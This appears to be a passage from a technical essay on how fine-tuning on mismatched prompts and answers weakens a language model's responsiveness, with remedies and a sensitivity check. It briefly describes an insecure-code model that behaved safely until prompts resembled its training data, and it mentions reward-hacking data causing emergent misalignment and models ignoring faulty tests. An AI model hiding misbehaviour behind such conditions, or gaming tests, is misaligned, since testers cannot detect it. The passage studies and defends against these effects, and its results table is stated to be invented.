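Ding's method contains a partial version of these pairs. Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Ding instead pairs one run with two requests, and trains the model to raise the run's probability after the fitted request relative to its probability after the original. Raising both probabilities by the same factor doesn't lower this loss, so the model has to use the request. Without this step, success fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. But the pairs never show what the agent should have done for the original request, which a full counterfactual pair would.

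Pairs can also introduce new shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, their model learned to follow whichever came first. And if the data contain only pairs in which a feature matters, the model may start to react to that feature even where it doesn't matter. For example, a user's guess should change the answer when it comes with a measurement but not when it comes alone, so the data need both cases, and the prompt has to show which one applies.

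Sometimes it is easier to ask the expert for reasons. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that watches a person pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot can't tell whether to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl. Moving the bowl would settle the question, but in this method the teacher instead puts a marker on the cup and describes the task in words. The robot uses both to filter what it sees during training. In tests, robots trained this way did better than robots that had to work out the relevant features themselves, especially in new situations. But the teacher has to know which features matter and be able to point them out. A developer who doesn't suspect that a model is ignoring faulty tests wouldn't think to mark them.

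### Mixing, rewording and sampling

Adding ordinary instruction data is the easiest remedy, but a small amount may not be enough. Suppose a share m of the training pairs follows a length instruction and the rest have answers of random length. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best policy is to follow the instruction with probability (1 + m)/2. With 20% ordinary data, that probability is 60%. If the remaining answers always contradict the instruction, the probability drops to m, or 20%.

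If the model can distinguish the added examples from the disconnected ones, it can learn to follow instructions in the first group and ignore them in the second. This would fit both groups perfectly, and a tester who used only ordinary prompts would not notice the problem. For example, the insecure-code model that Dubiński and colleagues trained with 10% ordinary chat seemed safe until the prompt resembled the code data. The added examples should therefore match the disconnected ones in format and subject, much as Tang and Khanna mixed harmless system prompts with the pressuring ones.

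Varying the wording of an added prefix can also help. In the length experiments, using four wordings for each kind of request worked better than using one. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, rewording the prefix restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one suppressed for two pairs of traits (French with capital letters, and poetic with skeptical). But for models trained on examples of reward hacking, rewording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment.

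Rewording prompts also can't fix training data in which the answers contradict the requests. If every answer is short and every prompt asks for a long one in a different way, the model is even more likely to learn to ignore what the request means. GPT-4.1 became much less responsive to length requests after training on short answers paired with requests for very long ones, even when those requests were worded in four ways.

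GPT-4.1 had written those short answers itself, so training a model on its own text is not enough either; the model has to write that text under the training prompt. Answers sampled that way did less damage in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment and in on-policy consistency training, but neither experiment measured how much the answers still depended on one specific feature of the prompt.

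### A check before and after fine-tuning

A developer can measure that dependence directly:

1. Choose a feature and write two versions of each test prompt that differ only in that feature.
2. Decide what should change in the answer, and measure how often it appears with each version. The difference is the model's sensitivity to the feature.
3. Repeat the measurement after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and sampling settings.
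4. Train a control copy from the same starting model on matched pairs, if possible the same answers under the prompts that produced them, and measure that too.

The control shows how much sensitivity the model would lose from fine-tuning on those answers anyway. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on short answers to requests for long ones. The following invented results use 200 questions, each with two versions of the prompt and one answer per version:

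| Change in the prompt | Share of answers measured | Original model | Matched control | Disconnected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" becomes "long" | Over 150 words | 5% → 90% | 8% → 88% | 30% → 55% |
| Request for a table added | Contains a table | 2% → 94% | 2% → 90% | 2% → 86% |
| A sound test becomes faulty | Reports the fault | 4% → 44% | 3% → 35% | 2% → 12% |

Sensitivity to length was 85 points at first, 80 in the control and 25 after disconnected training, so the mismatch reduced it by 55 points relative to the control. The same comparison shows a loss of 4 points for the table request, but the standard error is about 3.5, so this could easily be chance. For the faulty test, the loss is 22 points with a standard error of about 4.4. In this example, the damage spread to noticing faults but not clearly to formatting, and measuring length alone would not have revealed this.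 A second training run of each kind would help to rule out chance differences between runs.

Unlike the measure of spread in the length experiments, sensitivity also shows the direction of a change, and it is negative if the model does the opposite of the prompt's instruction. Counting how many answers differ between the two versions would be less reliable, because sampled answers can differ even when the prompts are identical.

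The developer should also repeat the check in a prompt format that did not appear in training, and include a change that should not affect the answer, such as an unsupported guess from the user. Without that change, a remedy that made the model alter its answer after any edit to the prompt would look successful.

### What an average score leaves out

A benchmark usually contains one version of each prompt, and the model's default answer often satisfies it, so the score is the same whether or not the model used the feature. Suppose only 5% of a benchmark's items contain a request that goes against the model's habits. A model gets 90% of these items right and 80% of the rest, for an average of 80.5%. After fine-tuning, it gets only 40% of these items right but 83% of the rest. Its average rises to 80.9%, although it now fails most of the requests that would reveal the fault.

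In Ding's results, relabeling with random requests raised the model's success rate from 8.2% to 20.4%, even though the link between prompt and answer in the data was broken. Success rates alone can't show whether the model also became less responsive to the user's request. To find out, a tester could give the model the same website with two different requests and compare what it does.
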